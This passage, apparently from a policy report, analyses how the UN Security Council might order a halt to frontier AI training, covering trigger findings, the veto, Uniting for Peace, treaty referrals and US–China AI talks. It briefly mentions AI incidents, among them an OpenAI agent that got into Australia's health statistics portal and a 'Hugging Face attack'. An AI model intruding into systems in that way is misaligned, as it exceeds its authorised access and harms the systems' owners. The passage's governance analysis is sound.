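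At an event the same day, Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, on which experts still disagree. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* also quotes Joëlle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, who called "investing in fear" unhelpful. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the Assembly did not bar people who work for AI companies. That may be acceptable on a panel that reviews research, but if the panel's finding could stop a training run by a competitor of a member's employer, the competitor would complain.

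The Panel is therefore better suited to helping write the criteria, or to checking another body's methods, than to making the finding itself.

### National institutes or a new body

National AI safety institutes have more of the necessary skills. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ people who test advanced models, sometimes before release. In late 2024 the two countries' institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But their access has mostly depended on voluntary agreements with the companies, and a company that expected a finding would halt its work would have good reason to withdraw.

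These institutes are also part of their governments. In 2025 the American centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and judged them less capable and less secure than American ones. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI was ahead. However good the tests were, China would not close its data centres because of a finding from the same office.

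One option is to have several institutes repeat the same tests. If both the American and the Chinese evaluators had to agree, the finding would be hard to dismiss, but each government could block it by instructing its own evaluators to disagree. Requiring agreement from, for example, four out of six national teams would avoid this. The teams would still need secure access to the model, which the developer would regard as one of its most valuable secrets.

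Twenty-two political leaders backed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September 2026. It asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, South Africa and Singapore, but no leader of a permanent Council member had signed at the launch.

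This proposal resembles the advisory finding, because the institution would call a meeting and governments would then decide what to do. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the proposal does not specify the thresholds or create a mandatory testing regime. But an institution with the right to verify would be much closer to a usable trigger body than the Scientific Panel is.

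### Would states commit in advance?

The main objection to a standing resolution is that governments will not accept an open-ended duty to stop work on models that nobody has built yet. They have refused a similar commitment to supply the Council with troops. In a Council debate in September 2025, the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI governance, according to the United Nations' summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

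Supporters can answer that waiting is risky too. The Scientific Panel's July report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act but it may arrive too late. Before the trigger is found to have been reached, governments also know less about which company will reach the threshold first, so they may agree more easily on a rule that could hurt any of them. This second argument is weaker for the United States and China, which both know that the company likeliest to be affected is one of their own.

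Drafters can also limit what states are committing to. The operative part of a standing resolution might read:

> *Decides* that, unless the Council decides otherwise, all States shall apply the training halt described in the annex for six months, beginning on the fifth working day after the Evaluation Body reports, by a vote of at least two thirds of its members, that a model has completed the listed research tasks without human help;
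>
> *Decides* that this resolution shall expire three years after its adoption.

The list of tasks protects states from a technical body that might stretch the word "dangerous". But a fixed list goes out of date, and developers who know it could train a model to avoid the tasks. A permanent member can veto updates if only the Council can make them, but if the technical body can make them, governments are again accepting rules they have not seen. One compromise, based on Resolution 2118, is for the Council to specify the ability to be tested and the purpose of the test, and for the technical body to settle the details. The body could keep the individual tasks secret until the test was over.

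The expiry date limits the commitment to three years, after which any permanent member could let the rules lapse. Three years is a long time in AI, so the Council might prefer a shorter period for the first resolution. The draft above would also let the technical body trigger repeated halts by issuing a new finding as soon as each one ends. Limiting each resolution to one halt would prevent this.

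To guard against a wrong finding, a separate team could repeat the tests within 30 days. If that team could not reproduce the result, the halt would end by default, as sanctions do when the Ombudsperson recommends lifting them. No permanent member could use its veto to prolong the halt, and a company whose model had failed the first test could present its evidence to the second team.

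## Would the permanent members let a halt pass?

A standing resolution would prevent the permanent members from vetoing the finding that triggers a halt, but any of them could still veto the resolution itself. In the other designs, they could veto the halt. Their statements and votes on AI since 2023 give some idea of what they would do, although governments can change position, as the United States already has once.

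### What counts as a veto

In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a Security Council resolution. Article 27 of the Charter seems to require all five to vote in favour, since a substantive decision needs nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In the Namibia case, South Africa argued that the resolution asking for the International Court of Justice's opinion was invalid because Britain and the Soviet Union had abstained. The Court disagreed, because Council members had long treated voluntary abstention as no obstacle to adopting a resolution.

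A permanent member's absence does not block a resolution either. In 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat, the Council recommended military help for South Korea. The Soviet delegate returned that August.

A resolution can even pass without a vote in favour from any permanent member. In December 1973 the ten elected members adopted Resolution 344, on a Middle East peace conference, while four permanent members abstained and China took no part. A halt could pass the same way, but it would bind governments that abstained as well as those that voted for it. China gave up little by abstaining when the Council authorised force against Iraq in 1990, but if the United States abstained on a halt, it would still have to make its own companies comply.

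Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, so any nine members could put a trigger finding on the agenda and hear from the people who made it. In December 2014 the Council took up human rights in North Korea by 11 votes to 2, over the objections of China and Russia.

Nine members might also be able to appoint a group to examine the finding. In September 1959 the Council voted 10 to 1 to have four of its members look into reports of fighting in Laos. The Soviet Union voted against and claimed a veto, but the Council's president ruled that the decision was procedural. That ruling is open to challenge because the great powers claimed in a joint statement in 1945 that an investigation could start a chain of events ending in enforcement, and so needed their agreement. They also claimed a veto over whether a question was procedural. No permanent member has used this "double veto" since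 1959, but the Council has never settled whether it is allowed.

### Why a state can vote on its own case

Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, and under a similar provision on regional bodies. The rule comes from the compromise that Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States reached at Yalta in February 1945. A great power involved in a dispute could not veto a recommended settlement, but it could veto enforcement measures against itself.

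Suppose Australia brought a complaint about the OpenAI agent that got into its health statistics portal, and asked the Council to recommend under Chapter VI that the United States pause similar training. The United States would arguably have to abstain, but it could ignore the recommendation because it wouldn't be binding. If the Council instead voted on a binding halt under Chapter VII, the United States could veto it.

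States have rarely followed the rule even where it applies. Argentina followed it in 1960, when it complained to the Council that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi war criminal Adolf Eichmann from its territory. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, and Norway's ambassador objected that Russia should have abstained under the spirit of the Charter.

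### The Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed giving up part of the veto to control a dangerous technology. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had appointed to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for an international authority. It would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a weapon, license the rest, and send inspectors into any country. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

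Much of this came from an earlier report by a committee led by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state. Baruch added swift penalties for any country that built a bomb or seized one of the authority's plants, and no permanent member could have vetoed them. The veto would have stayed in place for other matters.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and then work out controls. He rejected any change to the veto. On 30 December the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution endorsing the majority's proposals, and in August 1949 it tested its first atomic bomb.

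The dispute over the veto was only one reason the Baruch Plan failed. The plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, and the Americans tested two of them in the Pacific during the talks. Stalin had also ordered an all-out weapons programme in August 1945 and was unlikely to cancel it. Acheson thought the punishment clause did harm, and later wrote that Moscow could see it only as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance backing an American threat of war.

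A training halt would require less than the Baruch Plan did, because it would last only six months and start everywhere on the same day. But part of the Soviet complaint would still apply. The company whose model caused the alarm could keep using it during the halt, much as the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place.

### Who would be ordering itself to stop

The United States and China are "the two dominant players in AI development", according to Arab News. The other three permanent members have companies that train large models, but would lose much less from a halt.

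| Permanent member | Leading developers | Likely effect of a halt above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Stops the next models of several of its most valuable companies |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI | Stops its largest projects, though developers with fewer chips could continue smaller runs |
| Britain | Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner | Affects researchers in Britain, but the owner would bear most of the cost |
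| France | Mistral AI | Limits its main developer's plans to grow |
| Russia | Sber, Yandex | Probably little immediate effect |

In a September 2026 speech to the General Assembly, reported by Arab News, President Trump said of AI, "We're leading now over China by a lot", and promised to keep it that way. A government in that position would worry that a halt gives its rivals time to catch up. Developers below the threshold could keep training, and better algorithms would let them get more from each run.

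China would have the opposite worry if the model in the trigger finding were American. That model can carry out AI research without human help, and the halt would not stop its owner from using it to design better algorithms. The owner could end the six months further ahead, so China would have good reason to demand limits on the use of the existing model as well. The United States would find those limits even harder to accept than a ban on new training, because they would apply only to an American company.

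Permanent members have often used the veto to protect themselves. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance with the judgment, and the United States vetoed the draft resolution. In June 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia because it wanted its peacekeepers exempted from the International Criminal Court. Twelve days later, the Council gave it most of what it wanted in Resolution 1422.

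By the end of October 2026, Russia and the Soviet Union had cast 164 vetoes, the United States 95, Britain 32, China 23 and France 18. Britain and France have not cast a veto since 1989, so the votes of the United States, China and Russia are the most in doubt.

### What the five have told the Council

The Council held its first meeting on AI risks in July 2023, under Britain's presidency. China's ambassador warned against letting the technology become a "runaway horse", and the American delegate worried that governments would use it to censor or repress people. Britain wanted AI to be open, responsible, secure and resilient, while France stressed an ethical approach. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that the Council should be discussing AI at all. He thought the subject needed several years of expert discussion, which was already under way in specialised forums.

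The United States called the next major meeting, in December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. Guterres warned members that AI was outpacing governments' ability to control it (*Secretary-General Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’*). The United States then supported international principles for AI. It had sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, and China had sponsored another in July. The Assembly adopted both without a vote.

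By September 2025 the American position had changed. According to the United Nations, the US representative rejected central control of AI in that month's open debate and described "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation that endangered progress. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, saw resilience as the only way forward, and France pointed to a voluntary partnership it had launched with Canada in 2019. China wanted countries to reach a consensus on governing AI. Russia was more concerned that rich countries would benefit at the expense of poorer ones.

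South Korea, which organised that debate, had sent members a note asking them to consider what role the Council itself might play. The note and a transcript are in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council on Artificial intelligence and international peace*. Poland's president suggested that the Council lead the writing of rules for AI in armed conflict. Such rules would not affect civilian training. Yoshua Bengio told the meeting that countries may not trust each other, so any agreement on AI would depend on better technology for checking compliance.

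France was the only permanent member to join the four-government statement of 31 December 2025, which did not address governance. The Council returned to AI on 2 September 2026.

Three weeks later, on 23 September, French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired the meeting at which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* quotes Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, as telling the Council that there was "not a reason to pause its further development". ("Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's term for the most advanced AI.) He urged each country to make its own laws instead and warned that international discussions must not "drift towards global governance".

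China's ambassador, Fu Cong, by contrast, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to stay ahead. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes him as wanting technology companies to accept public oversight and all countries to promote open-source AI. An emergency mechanism could include a halt, though Fu does not seem to have proposed one. He might see a halt led by the United States as another attempt to hold China back.

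Barrot supported an international framework. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, argued that governments could not leave public safety to technology companies and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Neither statement commits the speaker's government to a binding limit.

The company heads asked for more than the American government was willing to give. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Council members that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, and a system for countries to report serious incidents to each other. Neither man asked the Council for a halt, though a president might find it easier to accept one if their companies did.

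Latvia organised another open debate on 24 November, about technology and the resolution of conflicts, including early warning, mediation and peacekeeping, according to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026). Guterres told members that they had "a special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising peace. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that an informal group of Council experts on technology had met for the first time six days earlier. The group might help members understand a trigger finding, but it cannot order anything.

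None of these meetings appears to have produced a resolution or a presidential statement on AI. The Council's president reads out a presidential statement on behalf of all fifteen members. It does not normally bind states, but every member must agree to it, so even a mild one on AI would need American consent. The Council has issued statements on related subjects, including technology in peacekeeping in 2021 and scientific developments in October 2024. A similar statement on frontier AI would be a modest first step, as the 1992 statement on weapons proliferation was a step toward Resolution 1540.

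### What their Assembly votes add

The General Assembly has voted on AI several times, and no permanent member can veto its resolutions. These votes are useful evidence of how governments behave when a resolution is not binding.

In 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a resolution on military uses of AI, joined only by Burundi, Israel and North Korea. The United States had supported a similar text the year before. It now feared a path towards "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

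That autumn an Assembly committee also adopted a text on the risks of putting AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9. The United Nations lists France and Russia among those against, and the United States also opposed it. Since at least three nuclear powers on the Council rejected even a non-binding text on military AI, they would probably resist a halt that covered government laboratories.

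When the Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach", The Republic reported. Since the United States objects to a panel that only reviews research, it would object much more strongly to a body whose findings could close data centres.

Russia's own draft, which the Second Committee approved in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, concerns the same panel and the UN's annual dialogue on AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to 72news.ru, a Russian news site citing the state news agency TASS. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) describes the text as opposing letting a few countries and corporations monopolise AI. The United States objected that the draft favoured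 particular technologies. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus, while Canada, Australia and New Zealand mainly disliked the procedure, EconoTimes reported.

EconoTimes may have overstated the number of abstentions. It gives 47, while Russian reports give 42, and it also gives 47 for a trade resolution approved at the same meeting.

Russia's support for this draft does not mean that it would accept a halt. The draft deals with advisory bodies, and Russia could support a larger UN role there while opposing Council power over training. The draft also leaves out military AI, which Russia's UN ambassador sees no reason to limit further.

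### How they would probably vote

Under its current policy, the United States would veto the halt in the invented example. It objects to both a pause and international control, so better drafting would not remove the objection. A frightening trigger finding might, particularly if American evaluators had confirmed it and the government already wanted its own companies to stop. The halt would then appeal to Washington because it would legally require China to stop too, which a domestic law could not do.

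China would be more likely to abstain or vote in favour if the halt also bound the United States and did not give inspectors free access to Chinese laboratories. It would not want to be blamed for blocking a safety measure after calling for emergency mechanisms. If the United States was certain to veto, China could vote in favour without risk of being bound, so its vote would be little evidence that it would obey a halt.

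Russia's vote is the hardest to predict. A halt would do little harm to its companies and would slow two stronger powers, the United States and China. But Russia questioned the Council's role in AI in 2023, and it vetoed the climate resolution in 2021 partly because it considered climate change a scientific and economic subject. It might also ask for something unrelated in return, such as relief from pressure over Ukraine.

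Britain and France would probably vote for a halt if the United States did. If the United States opposed it, Britain might abstain. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which France organised, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration that China signed.

### Uniting for Peace

If a permanent member vetoed the halt, the other states could take it to the General Assembly. Resolution 377, known as Uniting for Peace, lets the Assembly act when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace. The Assembly adopted it in November 1950, after the Soviet Union had returned to the Council and begun vetoing resolutions on Korea. Nine Council members, or a majority of all UN members, can call an emergency session within 24 hours. The Council's vote to call one is procedural, so no state can veto it.

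During the Suez crisis, on 30 October 1956, Britain and France vetoed two draft resolutions calling on Israel to withdraw from Egypt, which it had invaded the day before. They began bombing Egypt the next day. The Council sent the matter to the General Assembly despite their votes. In 2022, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine, five days after Russia vetoed a draft resolution in the Council. Supporters of a halt could therefore get a result in the Assembly faster than through most other UN procedures.

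A General Assembly resolution calling for a halt would still be a recommendation. In a 1962 opinion on peacekeeping costs, the International Court of Justice accepted that the Security Council's responsibility for peace is primary but not exclusive, but it held that only the Council can order coercive action. A government that kept training would therefore break no legal duty, and one that restricted its companies could not rely on Article 103 of the UN Charter to override a treaty.

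Assembly recommendations can still matter. In May 1951, after Chinese troops had entered the Korean War, the Assembly recommended that states stop sending arms, oil and other strategic goods to China and North Korea, and many did. The Assembly could recommend that states stop selling advanced chips to a country that kept training. That might inconvenience China, but it would work poorly against the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

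Britain and France halted their attack on Egypt within days of the Assembly's call for a ceasefire, mainly because of American pressure, especially the refusal to support the pound while the fighting went on. Russia, which faced no comparable pressure from an ally, kept fighting in Ukraine. An Assembly vote on AI would be directed at the United States, which has no stronger ally to make it comply.

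Winning the vote would also be difficult. Recommendations on peace and security need the support of two-thirds of the members voting for or against. Russia's AI draft received 79 of 136 such votes in committee, or 58%, and a two-thirds majority would have required 91. A halt might do better, since most countries have no frontier laboratory, but some would fear losing American aid or access to American technology.

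### Making a veto more embarrassing

Resolution 76/262, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in April 2022, requires the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency session on the subject. If a permanent member vetoed the halt, it would get priority on the list of speakers in that debate.

This duty falls on the Assembly, so the state that cast the veto does not have to attend, explain itself or change its vote. Liechtenstein led the proposal and the United States was among its co-sponsors, but vetoes have continued, including those of Russia and China on the Iran experts in September 2026. Public criticism might have more effect if the vetoed measure was a safety measure popular in the vetoing country. The debate would also let the technical body explain its finding to all 193 members.

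Some governments have promised to limit how they vote on the Council. France and Mexico launched a declaration in 2015 asking permanent members not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocities. That year a group of smaller states wrote a code of conduct under which Council members pledge not to vote against credible draft resolutions to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 120 states have joined the code, including Britain and France, but not China, Russia or the United States.

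Neither text is legally binding or covers AI training. Permanent members could make a similar promise not to veto a halt once an agreed body finds that a trigger has been met. But when France first promoted its idea in 2013, it made an exception for cases involving a permanent member's vital national interests. The United States and China would both claim that exception for their leading AI companies.

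Abolishing the veto would require amending the UN Charter. Under Article 108, an amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any one of the five could block it.

### The case for the veto

The great powers insisted on the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the smaller states to show what they would be doing to it if they rejected the veto. The founders were thinking of the League of Nations, which the United States never joined and which Germany, Japan and Italy left in the 1930s.

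The stronger argument is that if the Council could order action against a great power, the other members would have to choose between backing down and fighting it. The political scientist Inis Claude explained in *Power and International Relations* (1962) that the founders wanted the Council to be unable to act when the great powers were sharply divided, so that nobody could use it to force a confrontation. The Korean War shows the danger. The Council endorsed a military campaign against a Soviet ally while the Soviet Union was absent, and within months troops under the UN flag were fighting China.

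Critics answer that this justifies a much narrower veto than the one in the Charter. In 1945 Australia's foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, accepted the veto over enforcement but tried to remove it from decisions on peaceful settlement. His amendment failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Since then permanent members have used about a quarter of their vetoes to keep countries out of the UN. In 2017 Russia vetoed a 30-day extension of an inquiry into chemical weapons, though allowing the extension would probably not have started a war between great powers.

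A training halt lies between these cases. It would be a binding measure under Chapter VII, but it would not authorise force, and it would restrict civilian companies more than armies. The danger of war would come mainly from how other states responded if a great power ignored the halt. Without a veto, the Council could order the United States to stop but could not enforce the order, and China would have little reason to comply alone.

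A standing resolution would handle the veto better than Baruch's plan did. Baruch wanted to remove the veto over punishment, where the risk of war was greatest. Under a standing resolution, the permanent members would give up the power to block a single six-month halt, but each could still veto sanctions or force against a state that broke it. A government that feared being attacked under a UN mandate could accept that arrangement more safely, though the order would then depend on each side's willingness to comply.

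## By which routes could a halt go through the Council, and how do they compare with a treaty outside it?

Governments that wanted a training halt could ask the Council for an emergency order, write an AI treaty and send violations to the Council, or have the Council extend an agreement between the United States and China to all other countries. A group of states could also sign its own treaty without involving the Council. The precedents for all four routes come mainly from nuclear and chemical weapons.

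### An emergency decision

When an event alarms all five permanent members, the Council can act within days. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. That same day the Council demanded that Iraq withdraw, and four days later it banned almost all trade with Iraq. North Korea's nuclear tests provide a fuller record, because the Council responded to the same kind of event six times.

| Nuclear test | Resolution | Days between |
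|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1718, 14 October 2006 | 5 |
| 25 May 2009 | 1874, 12 June 2009 | 18 |
| 12 February 2013 | 2094, 7 March 2013 | 23 |
| 6 January 2016 | 2270, 2 March 2016 | 56 |
| 9 September 2016 | 2321, 30 November 2016 | 82 |
| 3 September 2017 | 2375, 11 September 2017 | 8 |

The Security Council has taken a median of about three weeks to adopt sanctions after a North Korean nuclear test. It took longer in 2016, when the United States and China negotiated in private for many weeks after each of that year's two tests. The second round of talks centred on a cap on North Korea's coal exports. The Council has imposed no new sanctions on the country since December 2017, and Russia and China vetoed an American draft for further sanctions in May 2022.

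AI systems keep improving while diplomats negotiate. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, tracks the length of tasks that leading models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic put the doubling time closer to four months, and METR has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure the newest models. At these rates, the length grows by 13% to 18% in three weeks and by 60% to 90% in 82 days. These are averages, and progress actually comes in steps as companies finish new models.

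To compare the Council's pace with the length of a training run, suppose a company starts a 29-day run of 10^26 operations on the day of the trigger finding. The Council could have stopped the run before it finished if it had acted as quickly as it did for four of the six North Korea resolutions, but not if it had taken as long as it did for either of the two in 2016.

North Korea may be too favourable a comparison. After 2006 the Council was adding to sanctions that already had a committee and agreed definitions, while an AI order would be the first of its kind. The Council took seventeen days to adopt Resolution 1373 and about seven months to adopt Resolution 1540. Council members could save much of that time by agreeing on the text of a halt order before they needed it.

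### A treaty that refers violations to the Council

Arms control treaties often make the Council the last resort against a state that breaks the rules. The treaty sets the limits in advance and usually provides for inspections, so the Council does not have to do either in a crisis. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argued that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed because of the warnings from technology company leaders. Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser under President Obama.

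Three existing clauses could serve as models for an AI treaty.

| Clause | Who refers a case | What comes first | What the treaty's own bodies can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA statute, Article XII.C | The agency's board | An inspectors' report and a finding of non-compliance | Cut off the agency's assistance, ask for materials back, suspend membership rights |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XII | The conference of all member states | Usually a request to put the problem right | Suspend rights, recommend joint measures to members |
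| Biological Weapons Convention, Article VI | Any single member state | Nothing, though the complaint should include evidence | The convention has no inspectorate or governing board |

None of these clauses obliges the Council to act, because a treaty cannot change the Charter's voting rules.

Under the IAEA's statute, the agency's board must call on the state to correct any non-compliance at once, and must report the case to the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The statute sets no deadline for the report. After finding Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, the board waited 133 days to refer the case, which gave both diplomats and Iran more time. A referral does not have to lead to punishment. In March 2004 the board reported Libya's secret nuclear programme to the Council for information only, because Libya had just agreed to give the programme up.

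The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members more options before they turn to the Security Council. They must bring cases of "particular gravity" to the Council and the General Assembly, but they can also act themselves. In April 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, after the organisation's investigators had blamed the Syrian air force for chemical attacks. Russia could not veto that decision. The suspension did Syria little harm, however. An AI treaty could use a stronger penalty, such as cutting off a violator's supply of advanced chips.

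The Biological Weapons Convention has the weakest arrangement. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States correctly suspected an accident at an illegal weapons plant, but it did not lodge a complaint with the Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation.

No country used Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had funded those laboratories under a programme to secure dangerous pathogens and detect outbreaks. UN disarmament officials had repeatedly told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia proposed that the fifteen Council members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted in favour. The United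 States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained.

The complaint failed mainly because few members believed it, but the procedure also contributed. Russia was the accuser, supplied the evidence, and was at war with the country it wanted to investigate. A Chinese complaint about an American AI laboratory, or the reverse, would meet the same suspicion if no neutral inspector had examined the case.

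Miotti's draft treaty has this weakness, because each government would report its suspicions straight to the Council. The parties would later negotiate an international agency that could adjust the limits and eventually lift the ban, but the draft doesn't give it the task of referring violations to the Council. The IAEA's clause would be a better model, with a technical report followed by a board vote that no single state can block. The drafters should add a deadline for the referral, perhaps ten days.

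Even a well-designed referral treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the Council could do little if the violator was a permanent member or a close ally of one. Members might also withdraw. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires only three months' notice to the other parties and the Council. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let a country give notice on the first day of a six-month halt and be free to train again halfway through.

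### A US–China agreement that the Council extends to everyone

If the United States and China agreed on a halt, the two most likely vetoes would disappear. The Council could then turn the agreement into an order for all states, as it has done with other deals between governments. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria's chemical weapons on 14 September 2013, and the Council adopted Resolution 2118 thirteen days later. The Council endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in Resolution 2231 six days after the negotiators finished.

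The US and China have started to talk about AI, but not about limiting it. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led that round, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) used standard diplomatic language, calling the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

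When Xi visited Washington later in September, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the talks. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised a meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

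The US and China have a good deal of work to do before they can use the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one notifies the other, and they will probably need dedicated technical staff. Triolo thought one side would be likely to call if an AI agent broke into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to call only about more serious incidents, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

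A halt would need much of the same machinery. Governments cannot respond to a dangerous model if its developer has no duty to tell them about it. With a hotline run by technical staff, a finding that would trigger a halt could reach Beijing or Washington within hours, but the hotline would only pass on information. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official whom VOA also quoted, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

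In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In the Chinese account, which was more general and is quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the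 two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control".

The Chinese government also reported a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, United Daily News reported. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the talks closer to a capability trigger, because a duty to test models would produce the evidence for a finding. But the duty would apply to finished models, so companies could still train the next one.

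The Council therefore has no US–China agreement on training to extend, and relations could worsen. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new limits on China's access to AI chips, which analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected to test the improvement in relations. The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

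If the United States and China agreed on a halt, they might see no need for the Council. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only those two countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. By that estimate, no third country would overtake them during a six-month halt.

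The Council could still help by stopping American and Chinese companies from moving their training to data centres in countries outside the agreement. It could also make the agreement harder to abandon. Either government could withdraw from a bilateral deal, but neither could cancel a Council order alone, since ending it early would take nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Each would therefore have some protection if the other changed its mind, for example after a US presidential election. A government could still break the order, openly or in secret.

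The resolution would need to do more than welcome the deal, because endorsement alone would not bind other states. A suitable paragraph might read:

> *Decides* that all States, whether or not they are parties to the agreement annexed to this resolution, shall apply the training halt described in it for six months from today;

If China and the United States drafted the resolution together, they would need seven votes besides their own and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Other governments would have little time to examine a text that two countries had written for all 193 UN member states. They might still accept it more readily than they accepted Resolution 1540, because China and the United States would bear most of the burden.

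In the United States, the main complaint would probably come from Congress, because a president needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify a treaty but can instruct the American ambassador to vote for a Council resolution without congressional approval. In 2015 the Obama administration had the Council endorse the Iran deal before Congress had finished reviewing it, although the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had asked the administration to wait. If Congress had to pass a law before the president could stop a domestic training run, its resentment at being bypassed could delay the halt.

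### A coalition treaty without the Council

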